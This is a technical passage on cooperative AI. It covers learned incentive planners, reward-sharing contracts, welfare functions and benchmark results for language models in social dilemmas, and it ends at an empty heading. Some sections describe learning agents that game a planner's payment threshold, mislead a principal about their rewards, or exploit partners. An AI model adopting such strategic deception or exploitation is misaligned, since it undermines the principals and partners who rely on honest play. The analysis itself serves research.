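The figure of 54 per cent for Chicken was probably still changing. Its standard deviation between runs was 29 percentage points, which suggests that some pairs were still moving towards an equilibrium in which only one driver swerves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players reached mutual cooperation in only 0.5 per cent of games, yet final welfare was 2.60, which is too high if both cooperated equally rarely. One player must have been slower to stop cooperating and received a lower payoff as a result.

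### Rewards, penalties and the planner's budget

The planner's payments changed as the players learned. At first the planner mainly rewarded cooperation, which cost little because cooperation was rare. Once the players cooperated nearly all the time, it switched to punishing defection, and the amounts it paid out fell towards zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider cannot fine anyone, so it has to rely on rewards alone, which cost it 2 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

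A designer could also make the players fund the incentives themselves. Baumann and colleagues tested a revenue-neutral planner, whose payments to the two players had to add up to zero. They also tested a planner that estimated the relevant values from observed play instead of calculating them exactly:

| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: mutual cooperation | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
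| Standard: average payment | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Revenue-neutral: mutual cooperation | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Revenue-neutral: average payment | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Estimated values: mutual cooperation | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| Estimated values: average payment | 3.31 | 2.65 | 4.89 |

The payments are averages per round. They appear to use the absolute values of rewards and penalties, since they are positive even when the planner's rewards and penalties cancel out.

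In the Stag Hunt, a planner that only redistributes money could make hunting stag dominant by transferring slightly more than 1 from a lone hare hunter to a lone stag hunter. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution works badly in this game because the planner needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less so, which it cannot do by moving money between the players. But the planner was allowed to make this transfer, and the results suggest that it usually succeeded. Seven runs near 99 per cent and three near zero would produce the reported mean of 69.2 per cent and standard deviation of 45.3 points. In the failed runs, the hunters may have settled on hare before the planner found the right transfer.

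The planner that estimated values did much worse and paid much more. In the Stag Hunt it paid an average of 4.89 per round to raise welfare by at most 4. Even this planner knows more about the players than it would in a real market, where competing firms would have reason to hide how their agents work. Baumann and colleagues propose inferring the players' parameters from their actions but leave testing this to future work.

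The experiments also included a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gains a player 1 point and lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by a third of a point. Without the planner, the players learned to defect. With it, they learned to cooperate with high probability. For comparison, promises alone would cost 10 per round in this game, while paying each player the sum of the others' rewards would cost 270.

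The method was less successful outside matrix games. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) applied it to the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a 3 × 3 grid. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take coins regardless of colour, their gains and losses cancel out on average.

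Over 250,000 episodes, the planner raised the total somewhat above zero, but results varied greatly between the five runs. In one run, an agent did worse than it would have if both agents had taken every coin. Baumann suspects that the planner had rewarded or punished agents for collecting coins of any colour. He calls the results mixed and the training process brittle.

### Whether payments belong in the welfare sum

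Baumann and colleagues exclude the planner's payments from welfare. If they had counted what the players received, the planner could have raised welfare without limit by handing out rewards regardless of what the players did. A payment in money is also a loss to whoever makes it. If we count the planner as a party and value its money like everyone else's, each payment cancels out, and the sum of the players' original payoffs is the right measure.

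The players' total payoff stops being the right measure when paying uses up resources. For example, a government may discourage useful work when it raises taxes, and a platform has to monitor its users. Suppose each unit paid out wastes an additional c. Rewarding mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma adds 4 to the players' total and wastes 2c, so it is worthwhile if c is below 2. Rewarding it in Chicken adds 0.5 compared with only one driver swerving and wastes c, so c must be below 0.5. In the Stag Hunt, nothing is wasted once both hunters have learned to hunt stag.

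A designer that cares only about its own budget will judge incentives differently from one that cares about social welfare. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024), a principal pays a learning agent to choose among several options and measures its success by its own reward minus the payment. It sees which option the agent chose but not what the agent earned from it. This principal would decline to pay 1 for a gain of 0.5, even if the payment wasted nothing.

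A fine transfers money, but a penalty that slows down a company's network traffic destroys value, and welfare should include that loss whenever the designer carries out the threat. During training, a reward is only a number in a program, so a developer can give as many as it likes. The drawbacks that matter there are the computing time and the risk of teaching the wrong behaviour.

### Taxes set by language models

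Later researchers have applied learned incentives to taxation, where the planner's budget balances by design. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as the planner and sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The 100 simulated workers, each also played by a language model, choose how many hours to work. The researchers drew the workers' skills from a distribution fitted to US census data. The simulation returns the tax revenue to the workers in equal shares.

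The standard benchmark is a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the tax rate on the next unit of income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is the average weight society gives to people with incomes above the level being taxed, a describes how incomes are spread at the top, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly income responds to taxes. With G at 0 and a at 2, the formula gives a rate of 67 per cent if e is 0.25 but 50 per cent if e is 0.5. A planner therefore has to know how people will react, and that reaction may change with the taxes.

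The language-model planner learned by trial and error. It proposed a tax schedule, waited for the workers to adapt, observed the resulting welfare and tried again. It reached 62 per cent of the best welfare found when it waited 8 steps between changes, and 90 per cent when it waited 128. Waiting 256 steps brought no further improvement. By contrast, Baumann and colleagues' planner could adjust after every game because it could calculate how its players would learn.

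The planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the actual US rates. A version of Saez's method that started from the planner's solution and tried changes to it raised welfare by 114 per cent. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with a language-model planner ahead of Saez taxation and two other systems. The ranking evidently depends on how well researchers tune the Saez schedule and on the simulated economy.

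Neither result is strong evidence about real taxes. Karten and colleagues divide each worker's utility by income before adding, so a unit of utility counts nine times as much for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $180,000. In the simulation with seven brackets, workers also lose utility when a language model judges that their simulated personalities would be dissatisfied with their taxes, so a gain of 93 per cent in this measure could come partly from fewer such judgements. All the workers and the planner ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

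Learned planners can use tools other than payments. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes earlier studies in which artificial planners increased cooperation in human groups by changing who was connected to whom. Agents can also pay one another under a contract, and Tewolde and colleagues found such contracts to be among the most effective mechanisms for language models.

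### Agents that anticipate the planner

The planners above assume that agents respond to current payments without considering how their behaviour will affect future ones. An agent that did consider this could exploit a planner that rewards cooperation only while it is rare.

Suppose the planner pays A 2 for each act of cooperation until A cooperates at least 90 per cent of the time, then stops paying and relies on the threat of a penalty. If B always cooperates, A earns 3 per round by always cooperating once the bonus stops. If A instead cooperates 89 per cent of the time, it keeps the bonus and earns 4.89 per round on average. The planner then pays an average of 1.78 per round indefinitely to an agent that would have cooperated without payment under a firm threat.

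A designer can prevent this by committing to fixed payments in advance, as Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider does. But if it commits too early, it may choose the wrong amounts and be unable to correct them. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies this problem for a principal that knows neither the agent's rewards nor its private circumstances, which change from round to round. Because the agent plans ahead, it may act against its immediate interest to mislead the principal about its rewards. The principal must therefore learn in a way that makes such deception unprofitable.

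### Planners with aims of their own

Whatever makes incentives effective also helps a designer that doesn't care about welfare. Monderer and Tennenholtz say that the outside designer in their model may act for the community or for its own benefit. Simple learners are especially vulnerable to a self-interested designer. According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, a principal can earn more from certain no-regret learners than from agents that respond optimally to its strategy.

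Electing the planner doesn't solve the problem by itself. Karten and colleagues let their simulated workers vote each year on who should set the taxes. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept their own utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's policy.

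A private planner can do harm at little expense, as the pricing game from earlier shows. Suppose the two sellers trade on a platform that takes 10 per cent of their revenue. It earns 1.8 if both charge 9 and 1.5 if both charge 5. The platform could announce that it will move any seller charging 5 down its search results, which would cost that seller 8. Charging 9 is then the dominant strategy for both sellers. The platform gains 0.3, the buyers lose 10 and total welfare falls from 27 to 20. Since neither seller cuts its price, the platform never carries out the threat, and a regulator who looked only for penalties imposed would find none.

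## Agents that share rewards or pursue joint welfare

Agents can also change one another's incentives without a planner. Willis and colleagues propose a contract under which each agent gives away a fixed share of everything it earns. In this reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

rᵢ′ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s) / (n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

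In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's cooperation costs A 1 and gives B 3, whatever B does. Under the contract, A bears only a share s of the cost and receives a share 1 − s of B's gain. Cooperation therefore pays if 3(1 − s) is greater than s, which is true for any s below 3/4. If both agents keep 70 per cent, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
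| A defects | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.2 in either case. The total in each cell is unchanged, because the agents only transfer rewards to each other. When both cooperate, each gives 0.9 and gets 0.9 back, so the contract leaves their rewards as they were.

### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues use the name "symmetrical self-interest level" for the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant. To calculate it for our two-player games, we compare what cooperation costs a player with what it gives the other. Against a cooperator, the cost is greed, T − R, and the other player gains R − S. Against a defector, the cost is fear, P − S, and the other player gains T − P. Cooperation is at least as good as defection in both cases if

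s ≤ (R − S) / (T − S) and s ≤ (T − P) / (T − S).

The smaller of these limits is the self-interest level:

| Game | Limit against a cooperator | Limit against a defector | Self-interest level | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Chicken | 2/3 | none | 2/3 | 1.13 |
| Stag Hunt | none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

Exactly at the limit, cooperation is only weakly dominant, because it ties with defection in at least one case. In the Stag Hunt, agents that keep half each get half the total. A lone stag hunter and two hare hunters both produce a total of 2, so a hunter whose partner hunts hare gets 1 either way. Stag becomes strictly better only if each hunter gives away more than it keeps. (Willis and colleagues use a Stag Hunt with R at 4 and T at 3, which has a level of 2/3.)

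Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, but the game still requires the most sharing because Willis and colleagues want cooperation to be the best choice even for an agent that expects the other to defect. Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer's "selfishness level" only requires a welfare optimum to be an equilibrium. It is the smallest fraction of total welfare that each player must receive on top of its own payoff to meet that condition. The selfishness level is 0 for the Stag Hunt, 1/2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 for Chicken.

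The price of anarchy measures how much welfare the worst equilibrium loses, while the self-interest level measures how hard it is to reach the optimum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where T is 3.01 and S is 0.99, mutual defection loses 4 out of 6, as in the network example, so the price of anarchy is again 3. The self-interest level is 2.01 / 2.02, or 99.5 per cent, so the agents could avoid the whole loss by exchanging about half a per cent of their rewards.

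The self-interest level also stays the same if we add a constant to every payoff or multiply all payoffs by the same positive number, because every limit is a ratio of payoff differences. It changes if we rescale only one agent's payoffs. It also depends on the externality, which we cannot infer from the agents' behaviour. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets an extra 3 when the other defects, A's cooperation gives B nothing, so sharing cannot make cooperation attractive unless the agents give away everything.

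### What the contract requires

Reward exchange requires a common currency that all parties value equally and a way to enforce the agreement. Two companies cannot transfer milliseconds of delay to each other, so they would have to convert the delays into money. For enforcement, Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, smart contracts that execute automatically, and programs that inspect one another before they play.

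An agent may also have good reason not to sign the contract. In Chicken, a driver confident that the other will swerve expects a payoff of 3.5 without the contract and 3 with it. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that in such a game, no transfer agreement can be rational for every belief an agent might hold.

One party may also object to how the contract divides the gains. Willis and colleagues consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first player's payoffs are three times as large, so mutual cooperation gives the players 9 and 3. The transfers that make cooperation dominant leave them with 6 and 2, plus a surplus of 4 that the first player must give up. If the first player kept the surplus, it would again have an incentive to defect. Giving it all to the second player would leave both with 6. Alternatively, an extra party, which Willis and colleagues call the lawyer, could hold the surplus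 and distribute it only among players who cooperated.

Like other forms of cooperation, reward exchange can harm outsiders. If the two sellers in the earlier pricing example pooled their profits and split them equally, a seller that undercut a price of 9 would receive 7.5 instead of 9, so both would keep the high price and the buyers would lose 10.

### Sharing among more than two agents

With more than two agents, it matters who affects whom. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the others a total of 3. The symmetrical version splits this equally, 1.5 to each of the other two, while the cyclical version gives all 3 to the next player in a circle.

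If the players divide what they give away equally, each receives a share (1 − s)/2 of each other player's reward. Cooperation then pays if 3(1 − s)/2 is greater than s, so the limit is 3/5 in both games. But in the cyclical game, half of every transfer goes to a player whose action doesn't affect the giver. If each player instead gives only to the player whose cooperation benefits it, the limit rises to 3/4, as in the two-player game. Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level as the highest limit that any such arrangement can achieve. It is 3/4 in the cyclical game and 3/5 in the symmetrical one, where choosing recipients doesn't raise the limit.

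The difference grows with the number of players. With n players and equal sharing, the limit is 3 / (n + 2), so 100 players could each keep only about 3 per cent of their rewards. In the symmetrical game, even the best choice of recipients doesn't raise this limit, because each player receives only a tiny part of the benefit of anyone's cooperation. In the cyclical game, players can keep three quarters of their rewards, however many players there are. Most real groups probably fall between these two games. If every player affects all the others but the effect halves with each step around the circle, the general level never falls below 3/7.

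Willis and colleagues find the best transfers with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The number of constraints roughly doubles with each added player. A 17-player game took 86 seconds to solve on a laptop, and the calculation soon becomes impractical for larger groups without a simple structure.

### Measuring the level in games with many steps

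A payoff table is not available for a game in which agents move around, see only part of their surroundings and cooperate to different degrees. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level of such games by training agents. They first trained agents that kept all their own rewards, then lowered that share in steps and continued training. Their estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish behaviour makes the test harder, because the agents have to leave a bad equilibrium.

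In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back faster when more remain, and a patch dies if someone takes its last apple. Groups of up to four selfish agents managed the orchard well, but groups of five or more stripped it. With seven agents, the average total was 295 when each kept 33 per cent of its rewards and 540 when each kept 29 per cent, so the estimated level is between 29 and 33 per cent. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and the estimate is between 25 and 29 per cent. One agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and received only its share of the others' rewards.

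The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has some mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the whole group. It was designed to look like a social dilemma, but sharing rewards did not raise the total reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats the shared kind benefits later when other agents eat the new ones. The selfish agents already had an incentive to eat the shared kind, but they had failed to learn this.

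These estimates come from one learning algorithm and five runs at each setting. Agents that had previously trained only alone also learned to cooperate at a share slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimates are best read as a guide to how much sharing leads these particular learners to stop behaving selfishly.

### Agents that learn what to pay or share

Earlier methods let agents work out the transfers for themselves. In 2020, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced an agent called LIO that learns to pay others. It has two parts, a policy that chooses its actions and an incentive function that looks at the others' actions and decides how much to reward each of them. Learning proceeds in four steps:

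1. The agents play, and each receives its own rewards plus any payments from others.
2. Each agent updates its policy using both.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own original reward in the second round of play, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

The agents play twice because a reward from another agent, like one from Baumann and colleagues' planner, works only by changing what the recipient learns. Yang and colleagues also tested ordinary learners that could send rewards as an extra action. These learners performed much less reliably because the benefit of giving a reward never came in the same game.

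In one test, two agents had to escape from a room. One had to pull a lever, for a reward of −1, so that the other could leave and receive a reward of 10. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9, while ordinary learners ended below zero. In Clean Up, one LIO agent learned to clean, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

Yang and colleagues also proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. But when they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. A payment of slightly more than 1 is enough, and it leaves the partner with about −2, no better than mutual defection. If the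 LIO agent paid from its own reward, it would still have about −1, so it would get nearly all the gain over mutual defection. Yang and colleagues call such exploitation an open problem and note that their recipients cannot refuse a payment.

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) criticized LIO and similar methods for not explaining where the extra reward comes from. In their method, agents only redistribute existing rewards, so the total stays the same. Each agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its reward and occasionally tries a small random change in how it divides the rest. If its results get worse during the trial, it moves its sharing in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it makes no adjustment. This resembles the Pavlov strategy described earlier, applied to sharing instead of actions. They derived the rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy that each agent can estimate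 near its current behaviour.

One test of D3C used a road network where a new shortcut makes everyone slower. Four drivers each need 65 minutes without the shortcut. Once it opens, each driver gains by using it, but all four end up needing 80 minutes. Ordinary learners reached this equilibrium, with a price of anarchy of 80/65, or 1.23. Agents using D3C came close to 65 minutes with the shortcut still open. In Clean Up with five agents, D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of ordinary learners. The D3C agents took turns cleaning, whereas among agents trained directly on the total reward, two always cleaned while the other three collected apples.

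D3C does not guarantee the optimum. In one run of a version of the Coin Game described earlier, agents learned to cooperate, defected for a while, and then learned to cooperate again. Willis and colleagues object that D3C trades welfare against the amount of sharing, so it can stop short of the best outcome. In later work, they look for the minimum amount of sharing that is sufficient.

### Concern for others as part of an agent's objective

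A developer can also build concern for others into the agent itself by making it maximize its own payoff plus w times the other player's. No reward changes hands, but the agent behaves as it would under a contract with (1 − s)/s equal to w. It cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if w is above 1/3 and in Chicken if w is above 1/2.

A smaller weight can still help agents that are learning. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish hunter prefers stag if the other hunts stag more than half the time. When w is 1/3, this threshold falls to a quarter. For two hunters that adjust their probabilities directly and at equal speed, the share of starting points that lead to mutual defection falls from a half to an eighth. This is consistent with a finding by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer, reported by Willis and colleagues, that such prosocial rewards helped learners reach the better equilibrium in a Stag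 Hunt.

OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, used a similar mixture. According to Gemp and colleagues, its developers gradually raised a "team spirit" setting by hand, which lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept from 76 to 20 per cent, at which point all five had the same reward. Other researchers penalize an agent for earning less than the average, which gives it a reason to punish those who take more than their share.

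Fine-tuning could also give a language model such an objective, if the developer scored its choices in training games by the players' total payoff instead of the model's own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation would then always score 2 more than defection. But the model might learn only to choose whichever option the prompt describes as cooperative. A developer could check this with the altered Prisoner's Dilemma in which defection raises the total, because a model that had learned to maximize the total would defect there. The experiments in this section used small networks trained for particular games, so they don't show how far a language model would apply the objective outside its training games.

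A principal may not want a generous agent. If A's agent always cooperates and B's is selfish, A's principal gets 0 and B's gets 4. The principals' choice between a generous and a selfish agent is thus a Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. A contract offers some protection because it also binds the defector. If both agents keep 70 per cent of their payoffs and give the rest to each other, a lone cooperator gets 1.2, more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. A principal gets no such compensation if the developer builds generosity into only its agent. A company that controls all the agents, as OpenAI did with its team, doesn't face this problem.

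### When altruism backfires

An agent that cares about everyone can even lower total welfare if the others remain selfish. Suppose A can lend spare computing capacity to B, and B can run its programs carefully or carelessly:

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the capacity | 4, 4 | 4, 2 |
| A lends it | 3, 6 | 0, 7 |

If both are selfish, A keeps the capacity and B is careful, for a total of 8. If A maximizes the total, lending is its dominant strategy because it raises the total from 8 to 9 when B is careful and from 6 to 7 when B is careless. But a selfish B then becomes careless, since most of the damage falls on A, and the total drops to 7. If B also maximized the total, it would be careful, and the total would be 9.

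Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, found the same pattern in traffic. The model has a continuous flow of drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic. Some are completely altruistic, like benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest are selfish, like human commuters. For a broad class of road networks, Brown calculated how much worse the equilibrium can be with altruists than without them. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. It is also greater when delays rise more steeply as roads fill up.

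These are worst cases, and altruism is safer in simpler settings. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) studies agents that each choose a single resource, such as a machine, whose delay rises linearly with the number of users. If a fraction α of the agents is altruistic, the price of anarchy for pure-strategy equilibria is at most (4 − 2α) / (3 − α). This bound falls steadily from 1.33 when no agents are altruistic to 1.2 when half are and 1 when all are. A platform that introduces altruistic agents gradually therefore needs to know how the agents affect each other, because welfare may fall before it rises.

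### When shared goals are not enough

Agents that all try to maximize the total reward may still fail to reach the highest total. In the Stag Hunt, mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when each hunter receives the sum of both rewards. In the Chicken game with a temptation of 6, the total is 7 if exactly one driver swerves and 6 if both do, so two drivers that want the highest total still have to decide which of them should swerve. If they can't communicate and they play the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each swerves with probability 7/8, and the expected total is 6.125.

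Reward exchange treats all agents alike, so it cannot settle which of them should cooperate. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. With equal sharing, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators can be equilibria, but the players have no basis for choosing among them. Unequal transfers can make one of these outcomes dominant if the players agree in advance who will defect.

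Learning agents have the same difficulty. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared everything equally collected fewer apples than one agent on its own. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have earned more if six had stood in a corner while the seventh picked the apples. The best results in that game and in Clean Up came from agents that kept more than an equal share, perhaps because an agent can't easily tell which of its actions helped when its reward depends on everyone.

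### Agents that disagree about welfare

Agents can also want to maximize joint welfare but measure it differently. Suppose agents A and B each choose one of two plans. If both choose the first, A gets 5 and B gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. A wants to maximize the sum of the payoffs, so it prefers the first plan, by 6 to 4. B wants to maximize the smaller payoff, so it prefers the second, by 2 to 1. Each would rather accept the other's plan than have both get 0, but if each expects the other to give way, they choose different plans and both get 0. These unselfish agents therefore face the same coordination problem as two selfish players in Battle of the Sexes.

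In some games, an agent that maximizes the sum of rewards takes advantage of one that maximizes the minimum reward. In Chicken with a temptation of 6, the agent that maximizes the minimum always swerves. The other agent then drives on, because the rewards total 7 if it does and 6 if it also swerves. It gets 6, and the agent that swerves gets 1.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) argues that such conflicts are an important obstacle in asymmetric bargaining problems, where different agreements favor different parties, but do not arise in purely cooperative games or simple social dilemmas. They do not arise in our three standard games, because the sum, the minimum and the product all favor mutual cooperation. In the example with two plans, each agent's welfare function also favors the plan that is better for its own principal. A principal could therefore choose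 a welfare function out of self-interest and defend it as fair.

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, treat the choice of agent as a game between principals. In this learning game, each principal submits a learning algorithm and receives the average reward the algorithm earns as a payoff. A set of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if no principal can gain by changing only its own algorithm. Clifton and Riché look for equilibria that also maximize a welfare function, and propose an algorithm called learning tit-for-tat.

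The algorithm learns one policy that maximizes the sum of both agents' rewards and another that minimizes the other agent's reward. After each episode, it tests statistically whether the other agent's actions fit those of a learner that is also maximizing the sum. If they don't, it punishes the other agent by using the second policy for one episode. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, two copies of the algorithm learned to cooperate with each other. An opponent built to cheat whenever the test would not detect the cheating also ended up cooperating.

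This solution works only if the principals agree on the welfare function. An agent that maximizes the minimum payoff would fail a test for agents that maximize the sum of payoffs wherever the two measures require different behaviour. The two kinds of agent could then punish each other repeatedly, each treating the other's behaviour as a defection. Clifton and Riché therefore say that principals need to coordinate on a welfare function and a class of learning algorithms before they deploy their agents.

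Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, ask which welfare function an agent should choose if its principal cares only about its own reward. They start from agents that pick the strategy with the highest payoff, assuming the other agent will observe it and respond in its own interest. LOLA approximates this reasoning. In Chicken, two such agents each expect the other to swerve, so both drive on and crash.

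Levi and colleagues keep the assumption about the other agent but replace the agent's own payoff with a welfare function. They call the result a welfare equilibrium, although it is not always a Nash equilibrium. With our standard Chicken payoffs, an agent that maximizes the lower of the two payoffs swerves with probability two thirds, the highest probability at which the other agent is still willing to swerve. If both agents do this, they play the mixed-strategy equilibrium and expect 2.67 each, compared with 1 from a crash.

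The minimum doesn't help in Battle of the Sexes because it is the same for both meetings. Levi and colleagues instead use a "fairness" function, which minimizes the difference between the two payoffs. This leads both players to the mixed-strategy equilibrium, where each has an expected payoff of only two thirds. The function also gives payoffs of 0 and 0 the same score as 3 and 3, so it is a poor measure of welfare in general. The minimum did better than fairness in a different game that Levi and colleagues constructed, and they know of no single function that works well in every game.

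They do show that a selfish principal can have reason to choose an agent that isn't selfish. In the Tandem Game, in which each player chooses a number, the rewards depend on what the two agents maximize:

| First agent, second agent | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Own reward, own reward | −30, −30 |
| Own reward, minimum | −6.24, −11.24 |
| Minimum, own reward | −11.24, −6.24 |
| Minimum, minimum | 0, 0 |

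A principal earns more with an agent that maximizes the minimum of the two agents' rewards than with one that maximizes its own reward, whatever the other principal chooses. This is the reverse of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a principal always does better with a selfish agent.

The best choice depends on the game and the opponent, so Levi and colleagues let agents find it by trial and error. Their method, WelFuSe, tries self-interest, the minimum and fairness over many episodes, and increasingly uses whichever gives the agent the highest reward. In Chicken, two WelFuSe agents learned to mix the minimum and fairness, and avoided the crash. Against an ordinary learner, a WelFuSe agent settled on pure self-interest because its opponent gives way. Like the minimum, the fairness function depends on the scale of each agent's rewards.

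## How language-model agents score on social welfare

Most of the agents in the preceding sections learned by playing the same game thousands of times. A language model usually reads a description of the game and answers at once, so its choice depends on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure the welfare these choices produce. Cobben and colleagues found that unaided models reach the welfare optimum in 61 per cent of their benchmark's scenarios. Tewolde and colleagues found that unaided models achieve only 7 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

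### Risk scenarios written as games

Cobben and colleagues released the benchmark GT-HarmBench in February 2026 and later revised it. They started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of harms that AI could cause. A language model, GPT-5.1, picked out 604 entries that involve several parties with their own interests, matched each entry with the games it could fit, and wrote a story for every match. It then discarded the weaker stories, which left 1,535.

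In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Speeding up alone is best for the minister and limiting alone is worst, but both sides are better off if both limit the weapons than if both speed up. The story is a Prisoner's Dilemma, although it contains no payoffs or mention of a game. Claude Opus 4.5 advised limiting the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast advised speeding up deployment.

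Each of the 15 models advised both sides separately. The researchers combined the two answers into an outcome and counted how often it had the highest sum of payoffs:

| Game | Stories | Average score | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Chicken | 379 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Coordination | 180 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
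| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| No Conflict | 28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In Coordination, the players only have to make the same choice, and in No Conflict, one action is best for everybody. The average score over all games was 0.61, and the models ranged from 0.33 for Qwen3 30B to 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.5. In Battle of the Sexes, two players who tossed coins would score 0.5, slightly more than the average model scored in that game.

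In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models recommended defection to both sides in 32 per cent of cases. In about a fifth of cases, a model either gave an unusable answer or recommended cooperation to one side and defection to the other, although both faced the same dilemma.

The choice of welfare function matters only in Chicken, and it made no difference to the optimum in 90 per cent of the stories. Since GPT-5.1 had generated the payoffs, the researchers replaced them with random numbers ranked in the same order, keeping the condition 2R > T + S in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The optimum again changed only in Chicken. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the average score fell by 8 points, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the figure of 0.61.

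Pairing the answers of different models lowered the average score by 6 points, and the scores of the most cooperative models fell furthest. Claude Opus 4.5's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma dropped by 44 points because many of its partners defected.

### Stories, numbers and the order of options

When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs to the stories, the share of optimal outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and a few others, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

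Removing the story had a much larger effect. When 14 of the models were given only a payoff table with actions called A and B, their average rate of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50 to 3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 98 per cent to zero. Only GPT-4o, at 29 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B, at 8 per cent, still cooperated noticeably often. The models' average score in Chicken stayed about the same, although mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, so they were not simply choosing an equilibrium.

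The order of the options mattered in Coordination, where both players could coordinate by picking whichever option was listed first. Shuffling the order lowered the models' scores by 10.5 points on average. GPT-4o's score fell from 69 to 52 per cent, close to chance, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 3 points.

The researchers also examined 12,255 explanations that four of the models wrote before answering. Arguments about maximizing one's own payoff were 27 points more common when the outcome was suboptimal, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when it was optimal. A model may justify a choice it would have made anyway, so we can't tell from these figures whether the arguments caused the choices.

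### Interventions that consist of a sentence

Cobben and colleagues tested five interventions on six models by adding a sentence or two to each story. The baseline score was 0.62. Adding a mediator raised it the most, by 0.31, and adding a contract raised it the least, by 0.03. The effects of messages, penalties and side payments were in between.

The mediator's sentence presented a particular action as the recommendation of a respected independent expert. The researchers chose the action that leads to the highest product of gains, which nearly always gives the highest sum too. A model could therefore get a high score just by taking the advice. A recommendation gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the models must have cooperated in most of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories for the average to reach 0.93. The result is good evidence that models defer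 to a trusted adviser, but it doesn't show that they respond to incentives.

In Chicken, two of the interventions increased crashes. With the contract sentence, each model read that the other had bound itself to swerve, so many of them drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent. Non-binding messages raised them to 26 per cent. Neither promise was enforced, whereas real contracts would have forced both drivers to swerve.

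### Four mechanisms for selfish players

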